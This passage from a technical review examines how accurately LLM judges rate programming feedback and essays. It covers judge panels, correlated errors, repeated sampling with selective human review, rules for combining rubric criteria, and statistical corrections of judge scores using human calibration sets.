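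The four-judge veto also separates good comments from bad less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro does alone. Youden's J, calculated from the true positive and true negative rates, is 0.26 for the veto and 0.37 for Gemini. By Collot and colleagues' argument, a real difference between two feedback systems would appear about a quarter of its size when measured with the veto, and a little over a third with Gemini. A developer who wants to compare systems might therefore do better with one well-chosen judge than with 14, and would need only a fourteenth as many calls.

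### An accurate estimate from inaccurate verdicts

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, and the veto did this better than the majority vote. After they repaired faulty outputs, the largest error for any of the six feedback-writing models was 4.8 percentage points with the majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. The worst single judge had been off by 17.6 points.

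The veto panel accepts 69% of the bad comments, and its estimate of the share of good comments is this close to the true share only because it also rejects some good ones. At its reported rates, it would wrongly accept about 313 of the 453 bad comments and wrongly reject about 248 of the 5,520 good ones. It would therefore overcount the good comments by about 65, or one percentage point of the total, even though about 561 of its verdicts would be wrong.

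The two kinds of error cancel exactly when

x = (1 − TNR) / [(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)]

where x is again the true share of good comments. For the veto, x is 0.691 / (0.691 + 0.045), or about 94%. Five of the six models were close to this point, with between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. If only 70% of a system's comments were good, the same veto would report 88%.

The veto's rates aren't the same for every model that writes feedback. Only 86.5% of the comments by the sixth model, GPT-4, were valid, so the veto's overall rates would have produced an overestimate of more than five points. Since no error was larger than 2.8 points, the veto must have rejected an unusually large share of GPT-4's comments. This is possibly because a third of GPT-4's bad comments referred to code that wasn't in the program, compared with 15% for the other models. Such comments may be easier to catch than wrong advice.

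### Missing verdicts and the choice of threshold

The unusable verdicts, about 9.7% of the total, affected the majority vote much more than the veto. A comment needed eight acceptances to pass the majority vote, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. A comment with seven acceptances, two rejections and five missing verdicts would fail, although most of the judges who gave a verdict accepted it. The four-judge veto would accept it because it counts only actual rejections.

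Before Jain and colleagues repaired the judges' output, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The vote must have underestimated the share of good comments, because even GPT-4, the worst of the six writers, had only 13.5% bad comments, so an overestimate could not have been that large. The panel looked harsh because of missing verdicts rather than the judges' opinions. Jain and colleagues standardized the wording of the verdicts, matched misquoted comments to the originals and corrected line numbers. This reduced the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. The veto's results hardly changed.

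If all 14 judges return a verdict, requiring 11 acceptances is the same as letting any four judges veto. If some verdicts are missing, the 11-acceptance rule is much stricter, because each missing verdict has the same effect as a rejection. A developer who uses a panel should therefore check how it treats missing verdicts before interpreting its scores.

The veto also needs human labels. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four because it gave the smallest error on the expert-labelled comments, as they acknowledge. Because they chose and tested the rule on the same labels, the 2.8-point error is somewhat optimistic. In their appendix, the veto's largest error on held-out writers is 4.4 points, without the data repairs. With different judges or a different mix of feedback, the best threshold could be two or six, and a developer without labels could not tell which.

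### Why 14 judges don't give 14 opinions

Combining judges that make the same mistakes helps little. As a rough benchmark, if all 14 judges had accepted 96% of good comments and 75% of bad ones, and had erred independently, a veto by at least four judges would have caught 48% of the bad comments and rejected only 0.2% of the good ones. The real panel caught 31% of the bad comments and rejected 4.5% of the good ones.

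Shared mistakes helped the majority vote. Fourteen independent judges with those rates would have caught less than 4% of the bad comments by majority, whereas the real panel caught 19%, apparently because some bad comments were obvious enough for most judges to reject. More diverse judges would therefore help a developer who uses a veto, but could make a majority vote accept even more bad comments.

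Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much independent information a panel contains. The formula is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If the judges always err together, φ is 1 and they count as one.

Nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had been labelled by 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would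 be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and, separately, using a standard statistical method for combining ratings from unreliable raters. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

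Comparing the panel with its best member is a little unfair, because identifying that member requires knowing the right answers. The best member was Qwen3-32B on the main set but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A developer with no labels may reasonably prefer a panel to a judge chosen at random. The task also has little to do with feedback, though the 14 judges of Python comments clearly shared many errors too.

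*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using judges from different model families wasn't enough to make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt. A shared prompt can mislead every judge in the same way, for example by leaving unclear whether a minor but valid suggestion counts as an invented error.

### Asking one judge many times

A cheaper kind of panel consists of one judge answering the same question repeatedly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Averaging these scores reduces the randomness, but it leaves any consistent lean untouched. If a judge scores a comment too high by b on average, and its scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of s, then

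average squared error = b² + s² / n

where n is the number of scores averaged. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same.

Suppose a comment deserves 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the judge gives it 0 with a probability of 10%, 1 with 30% and 2 with 60%. Its average score is 1.5, which is half a point too high. With one score, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.84 points. Averaging 20 scores reduces it to 0.52, and no number of repetitions can bring it below 0.5.

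Voting can be worse than averaging. The most frequent score for this comment will usually be 2, which is one point too high. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem here as with a panel. If a judge accepts a particular bad comment 70% of the time, the majority of 20 tries will accept it about 95% of the time.

When the model's provider reveals the probabilities, a developer can get the average from a single call. Huynh and colleagues scored essays and chatbot replies this way, using the formula

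r = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where sᵢ is a possible score and pᵢ is the probability the model gives it. For the comment above, r = 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5. A probability-weighted score is also finer than a whole number, which helps when many comments would otherwise tie. But it keeps the judge's lean, just as averaging does. If the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, the probabilities also reflect only that one line of reasoning, so repeating the whole call can reveal doubts that a single set of probabilities hides.

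Some judges vary so little that repeating their votes adds almost no information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated votes by Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on a test of instruction-following. By Kohli's formula, 20 votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05 independent votes. MiniMax's votes had correlations of about 0.7, so 20 of them are worth 1.4 independent votes.

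### Using disagreement to find doubtful scores

Repeated scoring can still help decide which scores a person should check. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a procedure called SURE. The models graded students' work rather than judging feedback, and they were too harsh, but the statistical problem is the same because their errors mostly went in one direction.

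The students were 46 psychology graduates in a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Three small models scored the students' answers to 130 questions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each model scored every answer 20 times, and the researchers used the most frequent score as the grade. They defined the model's certainty as the percentage of the 20 scores that matched the grade. If 12 of the 20 scores were 0.75, the grade was 0.75 with a certainty of 60%.

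Answers with a certainty below 70% went to a human grader. The researchers chose this threshold using the first assignment, then applied it to three more assignments and the exam. The table shows how many students received an exam grade within the range human graders had given them.

| | One score per answer | Most frequent of 20 | With human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 22% | 11% | 54% |
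| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 48% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59% | 76% | 80% |
| All three models combined | – | 48% | 85% |

Voting reduced the underscoring overall but didn't remove it. Across the four tests, it put more grades within the human range in 9 of 12 combinations of model and assignment, and fewer in the other three. Combining the three models without human review didn't solve the problem either. On the exam, the combination did worse than gpt-oss-20b alone, and on one assignment it scored a student 3.2 points too low on a ten-point scale. With human review, its largest error on any assignment was 0.4 points.

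Combining the models was most useful for finding doubtful answers. The combination's certainty separated right scores from wrong ones better than any single model's did, because models that made different mistakes disagreed. It sent more answers to humans, so it saved only 26% to 58% of their grading time. On its own, gpt-oss-20b saved 78% to 87%, partly because it gave high certainty to many wrong scores, which humans then didn't check.

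Korthals and colleagues also tried to make the 20 scores more varied, hoping to expose more errors. They shuffled the rubric, told the model to act as a strict, lenient, meticulous or sloppy grader, and translated the prompt into five other languages. Across more than two million calls, none of these changes made the grades more accurate, and translation often made them worse. More random word choice did help voting with GPT-4.1-nano.

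Two features of the study may make human review look better than it would be in practice. First, the researchers simulated the review by inserting a score from one of their human graders. They defined the correct score as the one most of these graders gave, so the reviewer had helped to set the standard. A new teacher would probably match it less often. Second, the models were small. In a follow-up analysis, GPT-5 did well enough that the researchers suggest large reasoning models might not need human review for grading.

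Agreement between repeated scores is a poor guarantee that they are right. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B mark short science answers as correct or incorrect ten times each. When they accepted nearly any majority, 98.2% of the answers received a verdict, and 77.4% of those verdicts were right. When they required all ten runs to agree, 85.6% received a verdict and 81.1% of those were right, so nearly a fifth of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

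By these figures, disagreement was still informative, because the model was right on only about 52% of the answers that the stricter rule set aside. But those answers contained only about 27% of its mistakes. It made the rest consistently, so reviewing the doubtful cases would not have found them. Deng and colleagues found that when the model could choose between five labels, it was generally more lenient than the human markers. For example, it often called irrelevant answers partially correct.

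Nobody appears to have tested SURE on feedback, but the votes of the 14 judges of Python comments give an idea of what to expect. In a set of 925 good and 75 bad comments, a teacher who read every comment that at least four judges rejected would read about 65 comments and find 23 of the bad ones. If one rejection were enough to flag a comment, the teacher would find about 55 bad comments but might have to read as many as 440 comments in total. Every judge would have approved the other 20 bad comments. Sending flagged comments to a teacher is still safer than rejecting them automatically, because most of them are good.

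### Combining the criteria

A judge with an analytic rubric gives each comment several scores, and a developer has to decide how to combine them. The simplest rule is to add them up. Another is to calculate the share of criteria that the comment meets. A stricter rule is to accept a comment only if it passes every criterion. Under Pareto dominance, one comment ranks above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

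The rules can give different results for the same comments. In the table below, comment A is invented, and the other three are real comments with human scores from Chen and colleagues' study. Comment B asks the student what x and y are and in what order the program prints them. Comment C is the earlier one that gave away the answer in parentheses, and comment D is the one that began "Super close!" A criterion counts as met if its score is above zero.

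| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Identifies a flaw | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives guidance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conceals the answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Conversational tone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of criteria met | 80% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Passes every criterion | no | yes | no | no |

A and B have the same sum, but A is unacceptable by Chen and colleagues' standard because one of its scores is zero. Pareto dominance ranks only two of the six possible pairs, placing A and B above C. It doesn't rank A against B, because A is better at identifying a flaw and B is better at concealing the answer. It doesn't rank D against any of the others, because D conceals the answer best but is worse in other ways.

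Weighting the criteria would improve the sum but would not solve the problem of zeros. Chen and colleagues would give the most weight to guidance, then to concealing the answer on a student's first attempt, then to acknowledging what is right. They noticed that the step from 0 to 1 mattered much more than the step from 1 to 2. A rule that fits their experience would first reject any comment with a zero and then rank the rest by weighted sum.

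How good a feedback system looks depends heavily on whether its results are averaged across criteria or each comment must meet every criterion. Human annotators in Koutcheme and colleagues' Python study found that GPT-4o's comments met 78% of the criteria on average, but only 39% of the comments met all six. Llama 3.1 8B's comments met 49% of the criteria on average, and only 4% met all of them. Both rules ranked the eight feedback writers in the same order, except that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5 swapped places. The choice of rule in that study therefore mattered much more for deciding whether the best model's feedback was good enough to use than for identifying that model.

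Requiring a pass on every criterion affects a judge's errors in the same way as a veto. Suppose a judge scores six criteria, recognizing a met criterion 96% of the time and a failed one 25% of the time, with independent errors. The rule then rejects 22% of flawless comments (1 − 0.96⁶) but still passes 61% of comments with one fault and 48% of those with two. Single mistakes also matter more under this rule. If a judge gives 1 instead of 0 for concealing the answer, a summed score rises by only one point, but under the all-pass rule an unacceptable comment may become acceptable.

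Huynh and colleagues report that conservative ways of combining scores tended to lower agreement between models and humans. They used Pareto dominance to compare essays scored on several criteria with the same essays' overall scores. They preferred it to a sum because they didn't want to invent weights for the criteria and because the two rubrics covered different things. For example, one rubric scored spelling and punctuation, while another told raters to ignore them. With Pareto dominance, however, a disagreement on any one criterion can change which essay wins or leave the pair without a winner.

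Huynh and colleagues scored each chatbot reply by the share of requirements it met. This treats every requirement as equally important, whereas a person giving an overall score may care much more about some than others. The researchers suggest that this could explain why GPT-4o agreed with humans less on the separate requirements (Kendall's tau of 0.17) than on the overall score (0.54).

That explanation is doubtful, because the lower figure appears to compare answers to individual questions, before any combining. Separate calls also closed most of the gap without any change in how the scores were combined. The study never applied two combining rules to the same scores, so it doesn't measure the effect of conservative rules, though it gives a plausible reason to be wary of them. A developer who has human scores for each criterion can compare rules without calling the judge again, by applying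 each rule to both the human's and the judge's scores.

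## Can a small set of human ratings correct the scores afterwards?

A calibration set, in which humans and the judge rate the same feedback, can remove much of a judge's average error. The correction works best when the judge separates good feedback from bad fairly well. Most judges of programming feedback don't, and correcting their scores is so sensitive to small mistakes that averaging the human ratings alone can be more accurate.

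### The basic correction

Let g be the true share of good feedback and P the share that the judge accepts. In these symbols, Collot and colleagues' equation for the share that a judge reports is

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

A developer can observe P by running the judge, and can estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) from the calibration set. That leaves one unknown. Solving for it gives

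g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, and 90% of a feedback system's comments are good. The judge accepts 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 93.9% of the comments. The formula recovers the true rate from this figure, since (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 90%.

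A simpler correction would subtract the judge's average error, which is 3.9 points here. But that error depends on the mix of good and bad comments. If only 70% of another system's comments are good, the same judge accepts 89.7% of them, and subtracting 3.9 points leaves 85.8%. The formula gives 70%, because it uses the judge's two error rates instead of its average error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula because it stays valid when the quality of the feedback changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

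### Why a weak judge makes the correction unstable

The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J. With a J of 0.21, this makes any error in the numerator almost five times as large. The table shows what happens when the judge accepts 93.9% of the comments and the developer's estimate of its TPR or TNR is slightly off.

| Assumed TPR | Assumed TNR | Corrected share of good feedback |
|---|---|---|
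| 0.96 | 0.20 | 86.9% |
| 0.96 | 0.25 | 90.0% (correct) |
| 0.96 | 0.30 | 91.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 94.5% |
| 0.97 | 0.25 | 85.9% |

A one-point error in the TPR distorts the corrected share more than a five-point error in the TNR, because most of the comments are good. If the judge accepted 97% of the comments, the formula would give an impossible corrected share of 105%.

Estimating the TNR to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 290 bad comments. If only a tenth of the comments are bad, humans would have to rate about 2,900 comments to find 290 bad ones.

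Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where n is the number of comments that only the judge rates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good comments in the calibration set. The first term shrinks as the judge rates more comments, which is cheap. The other two shrink only with more human ratings.

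Suppose humans rate 200 comments, 180 good and 20 bad, and the judge above rates an unlimited number. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected share of good comments is then about 15 points either way. If the developer ignores the judge and reports the share of the 200 comments that humans rated good, the interval is only about 4 points either way. The correction would need about 2,700 human ratings to be as precise.

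Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's scores takes fewer human ratings than relying on human ratings alone. If the judge's true positive rate and true negative rate (TNR) are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the most favorable case, where half the feedback is good. By their formula, both must be about 93% when 90% of the feedback is good. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback fall far short, since the best of them had a TNR of 53.5%.

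Another method, called prediction-powered inference, copes better with weak judges. It starts from the human ratings and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

g = share that humans accept in the calibration set + λ × (share that the judge accepts in the new feedback − share that it accepts in the calibration set)

The best λ depends on how good the judge is. For a useless judge it is zero, and the estimate is the human average. For the judge above, it is about 0.33 if the calibration set is a random sample of the same feedback. The disadvantage is that the human-rated comments must come from the system the developer wants to evaluate. A developer who has to collect human ratings for every new system loses much of the benefit of having a judge.

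### Reusing the ratings for a new feedback writer

The basic formula is more attractive when a developer already has human ratings for older models and wants to evaluate a new one without collecting more. Jain and colleagues had this situation in mind. Their regression applies the equation for P to many judges and feedback writers at once.

The 14 writers and 14 judges give 196 observed acceptance shares. The regression uses these to estimate 42 numbers: each writer's true share of valid comments, and each judge's TPR and TNR. The estimates are the values that best reproduce the 196 shares.

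The shares of comments that judges accept aren't enough to determine the writers' true shares. If a judge accepts 93.9% of one writer's comments and 89.7% of another's, it could be the lenient judge above rating writers whose true shares are 90% and 70%, or a perfect judge rating writers whose true shares are 93.9% and 89.7%. Adding more judges doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the writers' true shares could all be closer together or further apart and still produce the same results if every judge's rates changed to match.

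Human labels remove most of this freedom. For a labelled writer, the true share is known, and comparing the labels with each judge's verdicts gives that judge's two rates. The regression therefore minimizes

prediction error + 2 × error in the writers' shares + 1 × error in the TPRs + 10 × error in the TNRs

where the last three terms measure how far the estimates stray from the values in the human labels. To evaluate a new writer, a developer runs all the judges on its comments, adds the results to the table and repeats the fit.

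Jain and colleagues found the weights by trying different combinations. They take the weight of 10 as confirmation that correcting the judges' low TNRs is critical. The TNRs might also need a large weight because so few comments are bad. When 92.5% of comments are good, changing a judge's TNR by five points changes the share it accepts by less than half a point. The acceptance shares therefore provide little information about the TNR, and without a large weight the fit could move it far from its measured value.

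With no labelled writers, the largest error was 15.8 points. Using one labelled writer matched the best voting rule. With five, the error fell to 1.2 points, which Jain and colleagues describe as a twofold improvement over their minority veto, which had an error of 2.8 points.

The calibration error of 1.2 and the veto error of 2.8 are not directly comparable. Humans had labelled comments from six writers, so calibrating on five left one for testing. The "largest" error in each test was therefore the error on that one writer, and 1.2 is the average over the six possible choices. The veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors, so its average error must have been smaller unless all six were equal. The veto also had an advantage because the same labels were used to choose its threshold and measure its error. A fair test would choose the threshold on five writers, apply it to the sixth, and average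 the errors over all six choices.

The six writers were also similar, which makes small errors easier to achieve. A developer who used no judges and guessed that the sixth writer's share equaled the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression halves that error but requires running 14 judges on every comment.

The regression's advantage is clearer in the worst case. The guess would have been seven points too high for GPT-4, the weakest writer. With four or more labelled writers, the regression's largest error stayed below 4.4 points, the veto's largest error on held-out writers. The regression evidently captured that GPT-4's comments were worse than the others', which matters most to a developer deciding whether to switch models.

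The calibration set was not small, because humans had to rate every comment by a labelled writer, around a thousand on average. Jain and colleagues suggest rating only the comments on which judges disagree most. This would save time, but a judge's error rates on disputed comments differ from its rates on all comments, so the regression would have to account for how the developer chose the comments.

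### When the error rates differ between writers

Jain and colleagues assume that a judge's TPR and TNR stay the same from one writer to the next, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* how badly a comparison can go wrong if those rates differ.

Two judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

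| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the formula with shared rates made the error much larger because the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate rates for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead.

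The same thing could happen with feedback. Suppose a judge catches 25% of one writer's bad comments but only 15% of another's. If 93% of the first writer's comments and 90% of the second's are good, the judge accepts 94.5% and 94.9% of them. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the first writer's comments gives 93.0% and 94.8%. The correction increases the worse writer's lead from 0.4 points to 1.8.

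Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them before relying on shared rates. This check is necessary but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. Yet the shared-rate formula put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

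### Subtracting an offset from graded scores

For graded scores, the usual correction is to subtract an offset equal to the judge's mean score minus the humans' mean score on the calibration set.

Kucia and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for essays, where judges are usually too harsh. They tested how many human-scored essays it takes to detect a judge's bias, but they didn't test the correction itself. Starting with five essays, they resampled the errors 10,000 times and checked whether the 95% interval for the average error excluded zero. If it didn't, they added five more essays and tried again. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Where two numbers appear, they come from two parts of the same essay collection.

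| Collection | Criterion | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | 5 | 5 |
| | Conventions | 5 | 5 |
| | Phraseology | 5 | 5 |
| | Vocabulary | 5–10 | 5 |
| | Syntax | 10 | 5 |
| | Cohesion | 70–85 | 5–10 |
| DREsS | Language | 10–20 | 5–10 |
| | Organization | 25–525 | 15–155 |
| | Content | 95–100 | 340 in one part, never in the other |
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall | 20 | 515–1,460 |

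A large number in this table can mean that there was little error to correct. With the full rubric, the judge's average error was only 0.02 points for content and 0.05 for the overall score. The small numbers tend to be somewhat too low, because the procedure stops the first time the interval excludes zero, which can happen by luck.

Detecting a bias also takes far fewer essays than measuring it. For grammar with the short prompt, the judge's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.63 points (reconstructed from the published agreement and spread). Five essays are therefore enough to show that the judge is too harsh, but they give its average error only to within about half a point. With 100 essays, the margin is about 0.12 points.

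Correcting for even a perfectly measured offset would leave that 0.63-point variation. The human grammar scores had a standard deviation of 0.69, so a developer who gave every essay the average human score would do almost as well on individual essays as one who used the corrected judge.

The offset also depends on how researchers prepare the human scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, nearly half of the average human scores on ELLIPSE fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. Rounding them down would have moved every judge's offset by 0.47 levels.

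Sunkavalli tested corrections based on human-scored essays and found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. In the worst case, a judge was so harsh that it wrongly failed 56% of essays at a pass mark, and the correction reduced this to 10%. It did not remove each judge's particular disagreements about individual essays. Similarly, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a correction based on 100 calibration items removed nearly all of an average error of 0.71 points, and that using 1,500 items did not reduce the average error further. However, the reference scores in that test came from GPT-4, so it doesn't show how well the corrected scores would match human ratings.

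### When the scores bunch in the middle

Subtracting a constant can't correct a judge that overrates weak work and underrates strong work. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) found this pattern in all 18 open models they tested on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. On average, the models gave 2.15 to essays that humans had scored 1 out of 6, and 4.00 to essays that humans had scored 6. Kimi K2.6 bunched its scores toward the middle like the others, but its average error was only −0.01, so subtracting a constant to remove that error would have changed almost nothing.

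Rangel and Davalos used human-scored essays to learn five cut-points that divide the judge's scale into the six human score levels. With a single judge, this didn't help. Using 100 calibration essays, the best model's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the best model without correction. A judge that gives only whole numbers, mostly 2, 3 and 4, leaves few places to put a cut-point.

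The method worked much better after averaging the three best models and adding the length of the essay. With 25 human-scored essays, kappa was 0.72, and with 100 it was 0.76, about the same as the 0.75 between two humans. But length alone reached 0.69, more than any of the open models without correction. Length may be less useful for feedback, because a developer can easily prompt a model to write longer comments. A correction that rewards length would then raise that model's scores even if the comments were no better.

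### Correcting many groups at once

A judge's scores can be accurate on average but too high for some kinds of text and too low for others. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that corrects errors across many groups of items at the same time. It adjusts the judge's stated confidence that the first of two answers is better.

The goal, called multicalibration, is to keep the gap between the judge's confidence and people's actual preferences small in every group of answer pairs and at every level of confidence. For instance, take the pairs in which the first answer is longer and the judge is about 80% confident that it is better. If people prefer the first answer in only 60% of those pairs, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points for that group.

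CaLLM doesn't need a list of the groups. It converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, takes the difference, and adds the judge's confidence. An algorithm then searches the human-labelled pairs for patterns where the judge's confidence is consistently too high or too low, and corrects it. A developer can also name groups known to cause trouble, such as answers from the judge's own model family.

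The researchers tested CaLLM on five collections of paired answers, with the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The median reduction in error was 64% for groups defined by which answer came first, 60% for groups defined by length, and 46% for groups defined by model family. Naming the groups reduced the errors further. CaLLM also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, because some corrected confidences crossed 50% and reversed the judge's choice.

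CaLLM worked best on the largest collections, which had more than 50,000 pairs. On a smaller one, with about 3,000, two methods designed for order effects removed them better than CaLLM did, unless the researchers named the groups. All five collections compared pairs of texts, and the researchers leave the scoring of single texts to future work. CaLLM is therefore untested on the usual task in feedback research, scoring one comment against a rubric. In principle it suits the problem, since judges' errors vary with the criterion and with who wrote the feedback, but a few dozen human ratings would probably be too few to find groups with different errors.

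### Averages and single comments

The basic formula and the offset correct averages but don't change individual verdicts. In the first example, the judge accepts 939 of 1,000 comments. The formula correctly estimates that 100 of the 1,000 are bad, but 75 of those are among the accepted comments, and the correction doesn't identify them. The 61 rejected comments include 36 good ones. A school can use the corrected figure to decide whether a feedback system is good enough, but students would still receive the 75 bad comments.

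Subtracting an offset changes every graded score by the same amount. This can move work across a pass mark, but it doesn't change the order, so a bad comment that the judge ranked above a good one stays above it. CaLLM can change the order because it uses information about the texts as well as the judge's scores.

### New writers, new versions, new courses

A correction applies to one judge and one kind of feedback, and it can fail when either changes. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on matched material from GPT-4o and Claude. The judges did worse on Claude's version, by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40, although their ranking stayed largely the same. Some studies have to assume that the writer makes no difference. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the basic formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise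 similar points. It assumed that error rates measured on AI reviews also held for pairs of human reviews, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

A new version of the judge can also make an old correction wrong. In Sunkavalli's study, scores dropped 133 points between two Claude versions, which a school could have mistaken for a decline in its students' writing. Measuring the offset again reduced the false decline to 0.1 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes, though the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Developers can therefore keep a fixed set of human-rated comments and rerun the judge on it after every update, without new human ratings.

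Correcting scores for a new course is harder, because the old human ratings may no longer be relevant. Its students make different mistakes, and the feedback will contain different faults, some of which a judge catches more easily than others. Evidence from essays is somewhat encouraging. When Rangel and Davalos tested their combination of three models and length on each of seven writing assignments after fitting it on the other six, kappa averaged 0.74, though it fell below 0.70 for two. But those assignments shared a rubric and a scale. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another.

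The safest check is to have people rate a new sample. If about 90% of the feedback in the new course is good, 100 human ratings will estimate that share to within about six points without the model judge. If the corrected figure falls well outside that range, the old error rates probably don't apply.
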